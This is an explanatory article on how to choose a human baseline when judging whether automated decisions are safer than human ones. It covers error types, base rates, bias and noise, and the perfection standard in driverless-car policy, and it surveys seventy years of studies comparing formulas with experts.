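# Choosing the human baseline for judging whether automated decisions are safer

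## What is being compared when a machine is called safer than a person?

A human baseline is the level of human performance that people use to judge an automated system. Software now decides, or helps decide, who gets a loan, what a house is worth, which mole a dermatologist should look at and when a car should brake. The companies that sell these systems often say they are safer or more accurate than the people who did the job before. Whether that is true depends on which people they mean, how well those people were working, and which mistakes are counted.

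The news agency Reuters will not use an AI tool in producing news unless the tool's average error rate is lower than that of people doing the same task, according to its executive editor, Simon Robinson. Kahn (2025), in *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*, reported this commitment from a roundtable at Oxford's business school and described "better than humans on average" as the standard most companies use. By then Reuters had begun to translate stories automatically, because the software made fewer errors on average than human translators.

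In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists ahead of the story*, Reuters' chief technology officer, Ramachandran, says the agency's translation and summary tools produce drafts, which journalists then edit and answer for. One could therefore compare machine and human translations before editing or after it, and the two comparisons could have different winners. An average across translations also doesn't distinguish a clumsy phrase from a mistranslated threat of war.

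Any claim that a machine is safer than a person depends on five things, and changing any one of them can reverse the conclusion even if the machine stays the same. The decision is the exact step that passes from the person to the machine. The error is the harm being counted. Exposure is the number of occasions for error, such as miles driven or cases decided, and dividing errors by exposure gives a rate, so that a system doesn't look more dangerous just because it is used more. The ground truth is the record of what was actually the case, used to score both the person and the machine. The baseline is the performance to which the evaluator compares the machine.

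### Two kinds of error, and how common the condition is

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes that should have been a no, such as when an app flags a harmless mole as cancer. A false negative is a no that should have been a yes, such as when the app labels a cancer harmless. Most people would rather have an unnecessary appointment than a missed cancer, but a plain accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

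Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people examined. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app whose makers advertised 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well. If 20 people in 10,000 have a melanoma, that program makes 20 errors and is right 99.8% of the time. A useful app that catches 18 of the 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people makes 501 errors and is right only 95% of the time, so ranking by total errors would favor the program that never finds a cancer. Of the 517 people the useful app flags, 18 have cancer.

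People get base rates wrong too. *Clinical Reasoning*, a paper on psychological assessment, points out that many psychologists work in clinics where nearly every client has a problem, which makes it easy to forget what is normal outside them. Practitioners who ignore base rates produce false positives and false negatives.

The balance between the two errors can also shift while skill stays the same. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* distinguishes doctors' perceptual sensitivity, which is how well they tell serious injuries from minor ones, from their decisional threshold, which is how severe an injury must appear before they transfer the patient. Doctors who raise the threshold transfer fewer patients needlessly but miss more who should have gone. A machine can therefore miss fewer cases than people merely because its designers set a lower threshold,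 so a fair comparison has to include both errors.

### Bias, noise and the right answer

Errors also differ in whether they tend in one direction. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of the errors. If two valuers price a £300,000 house at £310,000 and £330,000, the bias is their average error of £20,000, and the noise is £10,000, because each error is that far from the average. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. In thousands of pounds, it is (100 + 900) / 2 = 500, which is 20² + 10².

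Noise is usually larger than the people in charge suppose. Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much expert judgments vary, and the median answer was 10%. When two of them gave identical policies to an insurer's underwriters, the median difference in price was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters given identical claims, it was 43%. This kind of exercise, called a noise audit, needs no ground truth, only several people who judge the same case separately.

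Olivier Sibony, one of the co-authors, said in the same interview that algorithms remove noise, since the same input always gives the same output. That holds for a fixed formula, but language models are less predictable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) ran one model twice over the same court judgments and found that the two runs overlapped by 78.3% on the legal issues they extracted and 73.2% on citations. Two human experts overlapped by 88.1% on issues and 97.1% on citations. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models were more consistent than physicians on clinical choices between two options. On their median case, 11 of 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times, while 25 physicians split on theirs by about 18 to 7. An open-ended list probably leaves more room to vary than a choice between two options, so an evaluator has to measure a machine's noise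 on the task being evaluated.

A split of 18 to 7 also raises a question about the ground truth, because for many tasks the "correct" answer is only the label that most experts chose. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that comparisons of AI with doctors usually ignore this uncertainty, and that neither experts nor models can be expected to score highly where the experts who labeled the cases disagreed. A low score in those cases may mean that the question had no settled answer.

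Some evaluators compare consistency instead of checking decisions against ground truth. A case study in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compared tender scoring by one person and one AI system with the existing arrangement of two people. Over 200 synthetic cases, the mixed pair's rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower, which is practically a tie. This method shows whether evaluators disagree more under the new arrangement than under the old one. It can't show which arrangement makes better decisions, because two evaluators who share a mistake will agree.

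### Predicting an outcome and deciding what to do

Many of these systems only make predictions, which affect people only when a person or a rule acts on them. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) therefore argue in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, not of the prediction model. Their example is a bank, which considers the interest rate and its own business strategy as well as the chance of repayment. Safety is also a property of the whole decision system.

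The same prediction can lead to different decisions when the costs and benefits differ. In a hypothetical example, a bank that earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £9,000 on a default should lend only where the chance of repayment is above 90%. A second bank that charges more and earns £2,000, with the same loss on default, breaks even at about 82%. The first bank would refuse an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying, and the second would lend. Parole has the same structure. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) separates forecasting whether a prisoner will reoffend from the later step of weighing the costs and benefits of release.

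An accurate prediction can even do harm. If a model gives a group of patients poor odds, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, which makes the model's predictions look excellent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyzes this problem formally and concludes that hospitals should monitor changes in treatment and patient outcomes ahead of predictive performance. Comparing how well a model and a doctor predict gives a hospital some useful information, but it doesn't show which of them makes better decisions.

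### Three standards

The perfection standard requires a system to make no harmful errors, or none of a specified kind, before anyone uses it. Few people defend it explicitly, but they often apply it by comparing the system with an imagined human. Collins notes in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* that benchmark tests use real people's scores, whereas debates about replacing doctors tend to picture an ideal physician with an excellent bedside manner.

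Current human practice is what the people now making the decision achieve, including the tired, biased and careless ones. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) states that the baseline is whatever the organisation does today, which may be a manual rule, an informal bias or nothing at all. Its example is a system for reducing pretrial detention, which the evaluators compared with the rule that court services already used to set priorities. The system produced a smaller and more equitable jail population than the old rule, a result the court could act on.

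The best achievable human process is the best result that people could reach with known methods at an affordable cost. One example is Sibony's main recommendation, which is to have several people judge a case independently and then combine their answers, so that nobody drifts towards the boss's opinion. McNeilly's "Best Available Human Option", proposed in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, sounds similar but means the realistic substitute given a person's time, money and access to expertise. If a homeowner will not pay hundreds of dollars for a lawyer, the baseline does not include one. This is close to current practice from one user's position, and it sets a lower bar than a reformed human process would.

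In an invented example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and its staff currently get 5,000 of them harmfully wrong. If two people worked through each case separately, using the same fixed questions, they would get 3,000 wrong. A machine would get 3,500 wrong. For simplicity, every error does equal harm and everyone agrees on the correct decision in each case.

| Standard | Harmful errors a year | The machine's 3,500 in comparison | Verdict |
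|---|---|---|---|
| Perfection | 0 | 3,500 more | Fails |
| Current human practice | 5,000 | 1,500 fewer | Passes |
| Best achievable human process | 3,000 | 500 more | Fails |

The machine makes 30% fewer harmful errors than the agency's staff make now, but a sixth more than they could make if the agency reorganised their work. The table holds the number of decisions fixed, which may be optimistic, because agencies tend to make more decisions when each one costs less. If the agency used the machine to make 150,000 decisions a year, the machine would make 5,250 harmful errors, more than the staff make now, despite its lower error rate per case.

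*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula that explains why the two-person figure is well short of zero. When k judges average their scores, the variance of the remaining error is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. With two judges, the variance halves if their errors are independent but falls by only 5% if the correlation is 0.9. Averaging does not reduce a bias that every judge shares, so a second opinion is good at reducing noise but does little to correct a prejudice that both colleagues learned in the same training.

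### Which human?

Other possible baselines fall between current practice and the best achievable process, such as the average person, the average unimpaired person, the competent professional and the best individual. Several of these exist for driving, including the "careful and competent driver" of British law, who drives better than the average driver.

The gap between the grades can be wide even inside one office. Suppose ten people share the 100,000 decisions equally. Nine make 320 harmful errors each, and the tenth, who is exhausted, makes 2,120. The total is still 5,000 and the average error rate is still 5%, but the typical member of staff has a rate of 3.2%. The machine's rate of 3.5% is lower than the office average but higher than that of nine of the ten people. An unimpaired standard would leave the exhausted colleague out of the baseline, and the machine would then fail.

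In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms instead of using an average. Their sample would be representative adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. They treat the median and the 99th percentile as separate marks, and consider the top score in the sample a somewhat stronger test, though its uncertainty is hard to quantify. By their measure, the machine in the example outperforms 10% of the staff.

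*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, uses the best human attempt as its baseline. At least two of its 24 recruited experts attempt each task. This baseline is demanding, but it partly reflects luck, because the best of several noisy attempts tends to be one that benefited from chance. The best individual also can't stand in for a whole human process, because the most careful person in the office cannot make all 100,000 decisions.

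European law does not choose among these grades. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find no adopted standard, guideline or case law that settles what is appropriate. They suggest starting from the job the system will do. In their example, a hospital has a dermatologist check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else depends on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. An app that replaced the dermatologist's check would have to outperform dermatologists, but lower performance might be enough if it only supplemented the general practitioner's visits.

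## Should a machine have to be perfect before it is used?

Perfection is the most openly disputed of the three standards in road safety. Jonathan Adkins runs the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the road safety offices of the US states. In July 2026 he complained that people had for years expected driverless cars "to be flawless" while quietly accepting human drivers who kill more than 36,000 Americans a year. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he called for "progress, not perfection".

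His complaint depends on an argument with four premises:

1. People can choose only among arrangements that exist or that someone could set up.
2. Every one of those arrangements produces some harmful errors.
3. While a machine stays out of use, the people it would replace go on making errors.
4. The machine does less harm than those people.

If all of this holds, waiting for a perfect machine causes harm that the imperfect one would have prevented. Few people would deny that every real arrangement produces errors. They disagree more about which alternatives are feasible, what happens during the wait, and what counts as less harm.

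### The nirvana fallacy

The economist Harold Demsetz made a general version of this argument in a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. The essay was about markets and governments, and according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, it criticized the economist Kenneth Arrow. Demsetz objected that economists would find a gap between a real market and an ideal one and conclude from the gap alone that the market was inefficient, which he called the "nirvana" approach. He wanted them to compare the market with other arrangements a society could actually have.

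Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, and each has a counterpart in arguments about machines. The "grass greener" fallacy is to think that the replacement for a flawed arrangement must be better, as enthusiasts do when they list human errors and assume software would make fewer. The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat an improvement as having no downside. A regulator commits it by delaying a machine and ignoring the errors that staff make in the meantime. The "people could be different" fallacy is to rely on people who don't exist, such as a doctor who never gets tired.

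Demsetz still allowed economists to use an ideal as a yardstick. They could measure how far each real option fell short of it and choose the closest. In the earlier example of an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, the ideal is zero harmful errors, but the agency doesn't reject an option for missing it. The present staff make 5,000 harmful errors, the machine would make 3,500, and a reformed process with two people on each case would make 3,000.

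Comparing real options is harder than it sounds. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of the nirvana approach, because Demsetz claimed to compare institutions but analyzed only one in a paper on property rights two years before his essay criticizing that approach. A company makes a similar mistake if it advertises software as better than people without measuring how well people perform.

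### Ranking options without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen reached a similar conclusion about justice. Valentini explains that Sen thinks people can compare real societies without a picture of a perfectly just one, and that having such a picture wouldn't settle the comparison. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and Idea of Justice* describes his examples. A person can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. And believing that the Mona Lisa is the perfect painting doesn't settle how a Picasso ranks against a Van Gogh.

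The painting example applies well to machines that make two kinds of error. Suppose one cancer app misses 10 cancers and raises 500 false alarms, while another misses 20 cancers and raises 100 false alarms. Knowing that a perfect app would make neither error doesn't help a hospital choose between these two. The hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more cancer.

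Critics reply that such weights need a basis. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that comparisons need an ideal theory. One of its hard cases is a society that could become more just in the long run by sacrificing one generation for later ones. Releasing a machine while it is still worse than people, so that it improves through use, poses the same problem on a smaller scale, and a ranking by total errors hides that problem. The reply shows that evaluators need principles for weighing harms, but not that they need a standard of zero errors.

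In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out a related warning in economics, the theory of the second best. If an arrangement can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the others may make the outcome worse, because one flaw can offset another.

A machine can be closer to perfect than the clerk it replaces and still leave an office with more errors after a supervisor's review. Suppose 100 of an office's 1,000 cases are dangerous. A clerk misses 2 of them and flags 200 harmless cases, which makes 202 errors. A supervisor then reviews only the flagged cases, keeps all the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. That leaves 22 errors, 2 of which are missed dangers. A machine that misses 20 dangerous cases and flags 50 harmless ones makes only 70 errors, but after the same review 25 remain, and 20 of those are missed dangers.

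### What a delay costs

In the agency example, the machine would make 1,500 fewer harmful errors a year than the present staff. Waiting four years to use it would therefore result in 4 × 1,500 = 6,000 more harmful errors, provided that early use would not slow the machine's improvement or provoke a backlash.

Both conditions matter. Suppose that after four years a better machine becomes available that makes only 500 errors a year. If the agency can switch to it either way, waiting has no benefit. If early use locks the agency into the old machine, an agency that waited would make 3,000 fewer errors a year from then on and make up for the 6,000 extra errors within two years. A backlash could do far more harm. If a scandal over the early machine made the agency return to its old methods for ten years, it would make 4,500 more errors a year than with the better machine, or 45,000 in all. A one-in-seven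 chance of that would outweigh the 6,000 errors that early use avoids.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research organization, did this calculation for driverless cars in 2017. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists what a user of the model has to assume: how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly driverless cars will spread, how much extra travel they will cause, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them.

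If driverless cars don't increase total travel, the lives they save in a year are roughly the deaths that would otherwise occur, multiplied by the share of miles they cover and by their safety advantage. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor*, put US road deaths in 2025 at an estimated 36,640. If driverless cars covered 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 180 lives a year. If they covered 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,000. A delay loses lives mainly because it postpones the years when driverless cars are both widely used and much safer. Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* similarly argues that if the fleet doubles every year, starting a year later means reaching saturation about a year later.

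RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of miles after 40 years. They save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The cars are about equally safe after 2040 in both scenarios, so the difference of 520,000 lives comes from the 20-year head start.

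Kalra and Groves compared introducing autonomous vehicles sooner with waiting for them to improve, across 500 scenarios. Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that over 15 years, introducing the cars sooner saved more lives under nearly all conditions. The two policies saved about the same number of lives only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

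Users of the model choose how fast people adopt the cars, and none of its inputs makes adoption fall after a fatal crash, so all five hundred scenarios could miss the same risk. Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life, and she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

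### What happened after the forecast

Kalra and Groves built the model to explore assumptions, some of which have proved wrong. No company put a car on general sale in 2020 that could drive itself everywhere. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* describes a chart of developers' missed deadlines as a "graphical timeline of broken dreams". Engineering problems caused much of the delay. Legal demands for perfection contributed little, since the federal guidelines in 2017 were voluntary.

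Driverless taxis started in a limited number of cities and are now far more than 10% safer than human drivers. The insurers' study that prompted Adkins's statement found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The cars therefore improved a great deal while there were few of them, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. This weakens the case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer so that they can improve, but strengthens the case for expanding a fleet that is already much safer, because each year of delay now allows more preventable crashes.

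Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a New York Times op-ed in which a neurosurgeon made this newer case. Researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and the op-ed applies the same principle to driverless cars. But trials usually assign patients to treatment at random, whereas robotaxis drive where their companies send them, so a fair comparison is harder. That January, before the insurers' study appeared, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) disputed the evidence. It also argued that there were many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, which would mean the choice isn't only between the machine and the status quo.

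### When zero is a reasonable demand

The agency's total of 6,000 errors gives every error the same weight. Suppose the machine also made two errors a year, each a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary one, and the staff made none of that kind. Those two errors would do more harm than the 1,500 ordinary ones that the machine avoids. A trial on 10,000 cases would probably include no such errors, because the expected number is 0.2.

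Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution. If an agency can correct wrong decisions, it can try a machine, watch the results and withdraw it. If it can't, any harm done during the trial is permanent. Someone could therefore accept ordinary errors but demand zero errors of a specific irreversible kind. Testing can't prove that an error rate is zero, however. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) estimates that even showing with 99% confidence that a car is safer than a human driver would take 482 million kilometers of driving without a fatal crash. A demand for zero errors works better as a design rule, such as sending every irreversible decision to a person.

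Some errors are alarming because no competent person would make them. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, lists several in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, including driving past stopped school buses and blocking fire trucks. He counts such errors as safety incidents even when nobody is hurt. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, he adds driving into flood water and onto light-rail tracks, and doubts that statistics will persuade people who have seen the videos.

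Strange errors matter partly because they suggest that the machine lacks some ability its testers assumed it had, which could cause different failures elsewhere. They also catch other people off guard, such as a child who expects cars to stop for the school bus. But people fall asleep at the wheel and drive drunk, which software never does. A strange error is a good reason to investigate and fix a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine does more harm overall than people do.

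Zero can also be a goal for a whole system, so a government can aim for no road deaths and still approve a car that sometimes crashes. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes a "safe system" approach to roads, which holds that human error is inevitable but deaths and serious injuries are not. It calls for engineers to design roads and vehicles that protect people when someone makes a mistake. The same document calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions from driverless cars. RAND's *The Road to Zero* also recommends doing more of what already works, including laws and enforcement.

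People can also use "nobody is perfect" to excuse poor work. By itself, the argument against requiring perfection would let the agency adopt a machine that made 4,999 errors, even if a few weeks' work could remove a thousand of them. It rules out a threshold of zero errors but doesn't establish another.

A Danish hospital's radiology department introduced a program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis on X-rays, and the program got the first patient wrong. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports how many errors colleagues then said they would accept. The 44 whose answers were analyzed accepted 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. In an earlier validation, the program's error rate was 13%, while human readers' rates were 10% to 14%. The paper also asks whether a slightly less accurate machine might be worth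 using if it reduced the workload. It might be, for a low-risk diagnosis in an understaffed department, but that argument is about workload, while the argument against requiring perfection assumes that the machine does less harm.

### How much safer people want machines to be

Drivers also ask more of machines than of people. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. In one, only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving taxi that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

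That answer doesn't prove overconfidence. A few terrible drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most people are safer than average, just as nine of the ten staff in the earlier example beat their office's average. The second study avoided this problem because people estimated what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, although only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. A driver who is that safe would have a good reason to refuse a car only slightly better than average, but many people who think they are that safe are wrong.

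In the third study, the researchers told half the participants about this bias. Those participants lowered their ranking of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less safety from human taxi drivers, but the safety they demanded from self-driving cars did not fall significantly. Across the study, people wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. Distrust of machines therefore seems to raise the level of safety people demand, however they rate their own driving.

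Surveys in Asia found a larger gap. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, used a method from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). One group rated the acceptability of various death rates from human driving, and another group rated the same rates for self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the death rates that equal shares of each group accepted. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be on average 4.7 times as safe as human drivers in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea. In a follow-up, young Koreans found the risk of a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as an ordinary taxi about as acceptable as the ordinary taxi's risk, but the self-driving taxi still frightened them more.

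People don't always live by the limits they give in surveys. Half of the South Korean participants said they would accept human driving only at about an eighth of the country's actual death rate, yet people there still use the roads. The gap between the limits set for human drivers and for machines may be more informative than the limits themselves. The samples were also unrepresentative, and few participants anywhere had ridden in a driverless car.

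People's answers also depend on what they are asked. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by DG Cities, describes a British survey in which 36.8% of respondents would use a driverless car as safe as a careful and competent driver. The share rose to 56.5% if the car was slightly safer and to about three-quarters if it was much safer. In a second survey, from February 2025, a promised 10% cut in deaths and serious injuries almost doubled support for introducing the cars widely, compared with no change. Few of Shariff's respondents, however, were willing to ride in a car offering the same 10% improvement. One possible reason is that people want less automation for themselves than for others, a finding Rafe and Das cite from earlier work.

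Medical surveys show a similar range. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted disease-screening AI to outperform the average specialist, and about a fifth of the radiologists and dermatologists wanted it to outperform the best. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* forgave radiologists for missing a cancer because people make mistakes, but most expected technology to make none. Two worried that a machine would repeat its mistake across many patients.

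In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, by contrast, patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, ranked combinations of features. The error rate and whether there was a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision, and they hardly cared whether the checker was human. The double standard may therefore shrink when people have to choose between options with error rates shown side by side.

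Adkins hopes that reminding people of the human death toll will change their minds, but the evidence for this is weak. Rafe and Das analyzed a national US survey and found that people who worried more about local driving rated AI driving slightly higher, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which almost cancelled the effect. The UK government reports a DG Cities finding that messages about a driverless car's safety features worked better than messages about human error.

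Regulators can't derive a safe threshold from these surveys, but the surveys do help predict a backlash. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of harming them. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid being hurt by something meant to protect them. If drivers react the same way, an early fatal crash could set driverless cars back further than their overall record would justify.

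According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, Families for Safe Streets wants driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full-scale commercial deployment. The US group, founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously hurt in crashes, proposed this standard in June 2026. It means 90% fewer crashes, the strictest threshold that Kalra and Groves tested. The British government proposed a lower standard the same month, equivalence with a careful and competent driver, partly because it expected a stricter one to delay the safety benefits.

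## How have formulas fared against experts in seventy years of studies?

A threshold such as "ten times safer" means little until someone has measured how well people do the job. Sociologists and psychologists have made such measurements for other decisions since the 1920s. They give experts and a simple formula the same cases, then compare both sets of predictions with the outcomes. The formulas have usually won or tied. How often they won depends on which studies a reviewer includes and how big a lead counts as a win. Few of the studies tested people working in the best way they could.

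### A parole score from 1928

Hornell Hart suggested in 1923 that parole boards could score prisoners on facts associated with past success. The sociologist Ernest Burgess tried this in Illinois. As Schuessler (1955) explains in *Parole Prediction*, Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, by 21 facts, such as the type of offense and the number of associates. A man got one point for each fact that put him in a group with a lower violation rate than average. Burgess added up the points, so every fact counted equally.

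His published table covers 1,000 men. Of the 68 with 16 points or more, one broke parole. Of the 25 with two to four points, 19 did.

Burgess also compared the score with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists, and later writers give different results. The psychologist Paul Meehl, in a 1954 account quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reported that the score was right for 76% of the men it expected to succeed and 69% of those it expected to fail. Recht gives 86% and 51%. Both pairs of numbers follow from Burgess's table, Meehl's if a man needs seven points to count as a likely success and Recht's if he needs ten.

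| Forecaster | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, seven points needed | 76% | 69% |
| Score, ten points needed | 86% | 51% |

With the lower cutoff, the score was much better than both psychiatrists at predicting failure and a little worse at predicting success. With the higher cutoff, it matched or beat them at predicting both. The psychiatrists had another advantage because they could label a man doubtful and make no forecast, while the score was used to make a forecast for every man. Nobody knows how many men they labeled doubtful.

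The formula beat the experts, but neither did very well. In the table, 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so a forecast that every man would succeed would have been right 715 times. The score with the lower cutoff was right 757 times, which is about 15% fewer errors. That is close to the average reduction of 16% that Schuessler cites from a check of 22 published parole tables.

The tables also went out of date. Michael Hakeem tested the 1938 Illinois table on 1,108 men paroled in the next two years, and at every level of risk they broke parole less often than it predicted.

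In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several inmates to estimate the parole prospects of 150 fellow prisoners they knew. When Lloyd Ohlin and Richard Lawrence later traced 110 of the men, they found that the inmates' estimates had been almost as accurate as Burgess's method, though neither did much better than the overall violation rate.

### Meehl's fair contest

Meehl collected the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Its main contribution was to separate the facts about a case from the way they are combined. A formula can use an interviewer's impression once it is recorded as a rating, and an expert can use test scores. Meehl asked whether the collected facts are better combined in a person's head (clinical judgment) or by a fixed rule (mechanical prediction). He called a rule actuarial if it was based on how often things had happened in the past.

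A comparison between a formula and an expert is fair only under certain conditions. The formula must not have any facts that the expert lacks. The question must have a short list of possible answers, and the evaluator must score both sides on their average over many cases. According to Recht, Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The evaluator must also test the formula on new cases, because a rule fitted to one group of people will look better on that group than on others. Some of Meehl's studies did not meet this last condition. But eight of the 15 that combined several facts used weights that someone had simply chosen, which put the formula at a disadvantage.

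In a typical contest, Theodore Sarbin followed 162 new students at the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades from two numbers, high school rank and a college aptitude score. Five counselors, four with doctorates, made the same predictions using those two numbers as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form the student had filled out, and an interview.

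Sarbin scored the clerk's equation and the counselors by the correlation between their predictions and the grades. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in ranking and spacing, and 0 means no relationship. For the 89 women, the equation scored 0.70 and the counselors 0.69. For the 73 men, the equation scored 0.45 and the counselors 0.35.

Meehl treated the result as a tie, but in 1996 he and Grove called the difference for men significant in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. With only 73 men, Meehl's earlier reading looks safer, but the counselors clearly gained nothing from their extra information.

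Meehl had between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate, and a later statistical correction made the exception a tie. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training or school, a return to crime, or recovery from a serious mental illness, and he didn't think they justified a general law.

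Paul Meehl returned to the subject in 1989 with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, in a *Science* article called "Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment". By then nearly 100 studies had compared formulas with experts, and the formula had equaled or beaten the experts in virtually all of them.

One of their main examples was Lewis Goldberg's work on a long personality questionnaire that psychologists used to tell neurosis from psychosis. Goldberg gave the answers of 861 patients to 29 judges, some of them trainees. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. Some judges then practiced on hundreds of new cases, seeing the correct diagnosis after each one, but none reached 70%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical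 Prediction*, later listed ten areas in which studies favored statistical prediction.

### Who won, and by how much

Three meta-analyses have since pooled the results of many earlier studies to measure how formulas compare with experts. William Grove, David Zald and colleagues produced the largest. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule in predicting health or behavior, and found 136. The experts included psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers and members of parole boards.

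The researchers excluded studies in which the experts and the formula judged different people, or in which the formula had information the experts lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the experts had more information than the formula. This may explain some of the experts' wins, but their losses can't be due to knowing less than the formula.

Grove and Meehl put every result on a common scale and required a gap of at least 0.1 for a win. In the middle of the scale, that is the difference between being right 60% and 50% of the time, or between correlations of 0.57 and 0.50. By this rule, formulas won 64 studies (47%), experts won 8 (6%), and 64 (47%) were ties.

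Other accounts differ slightly. Recht gives the threshold as five percentage points, which is about right only where one side is correct 90% of the time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gives ranges in its summary because the researchers analyzed the data in several ways. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

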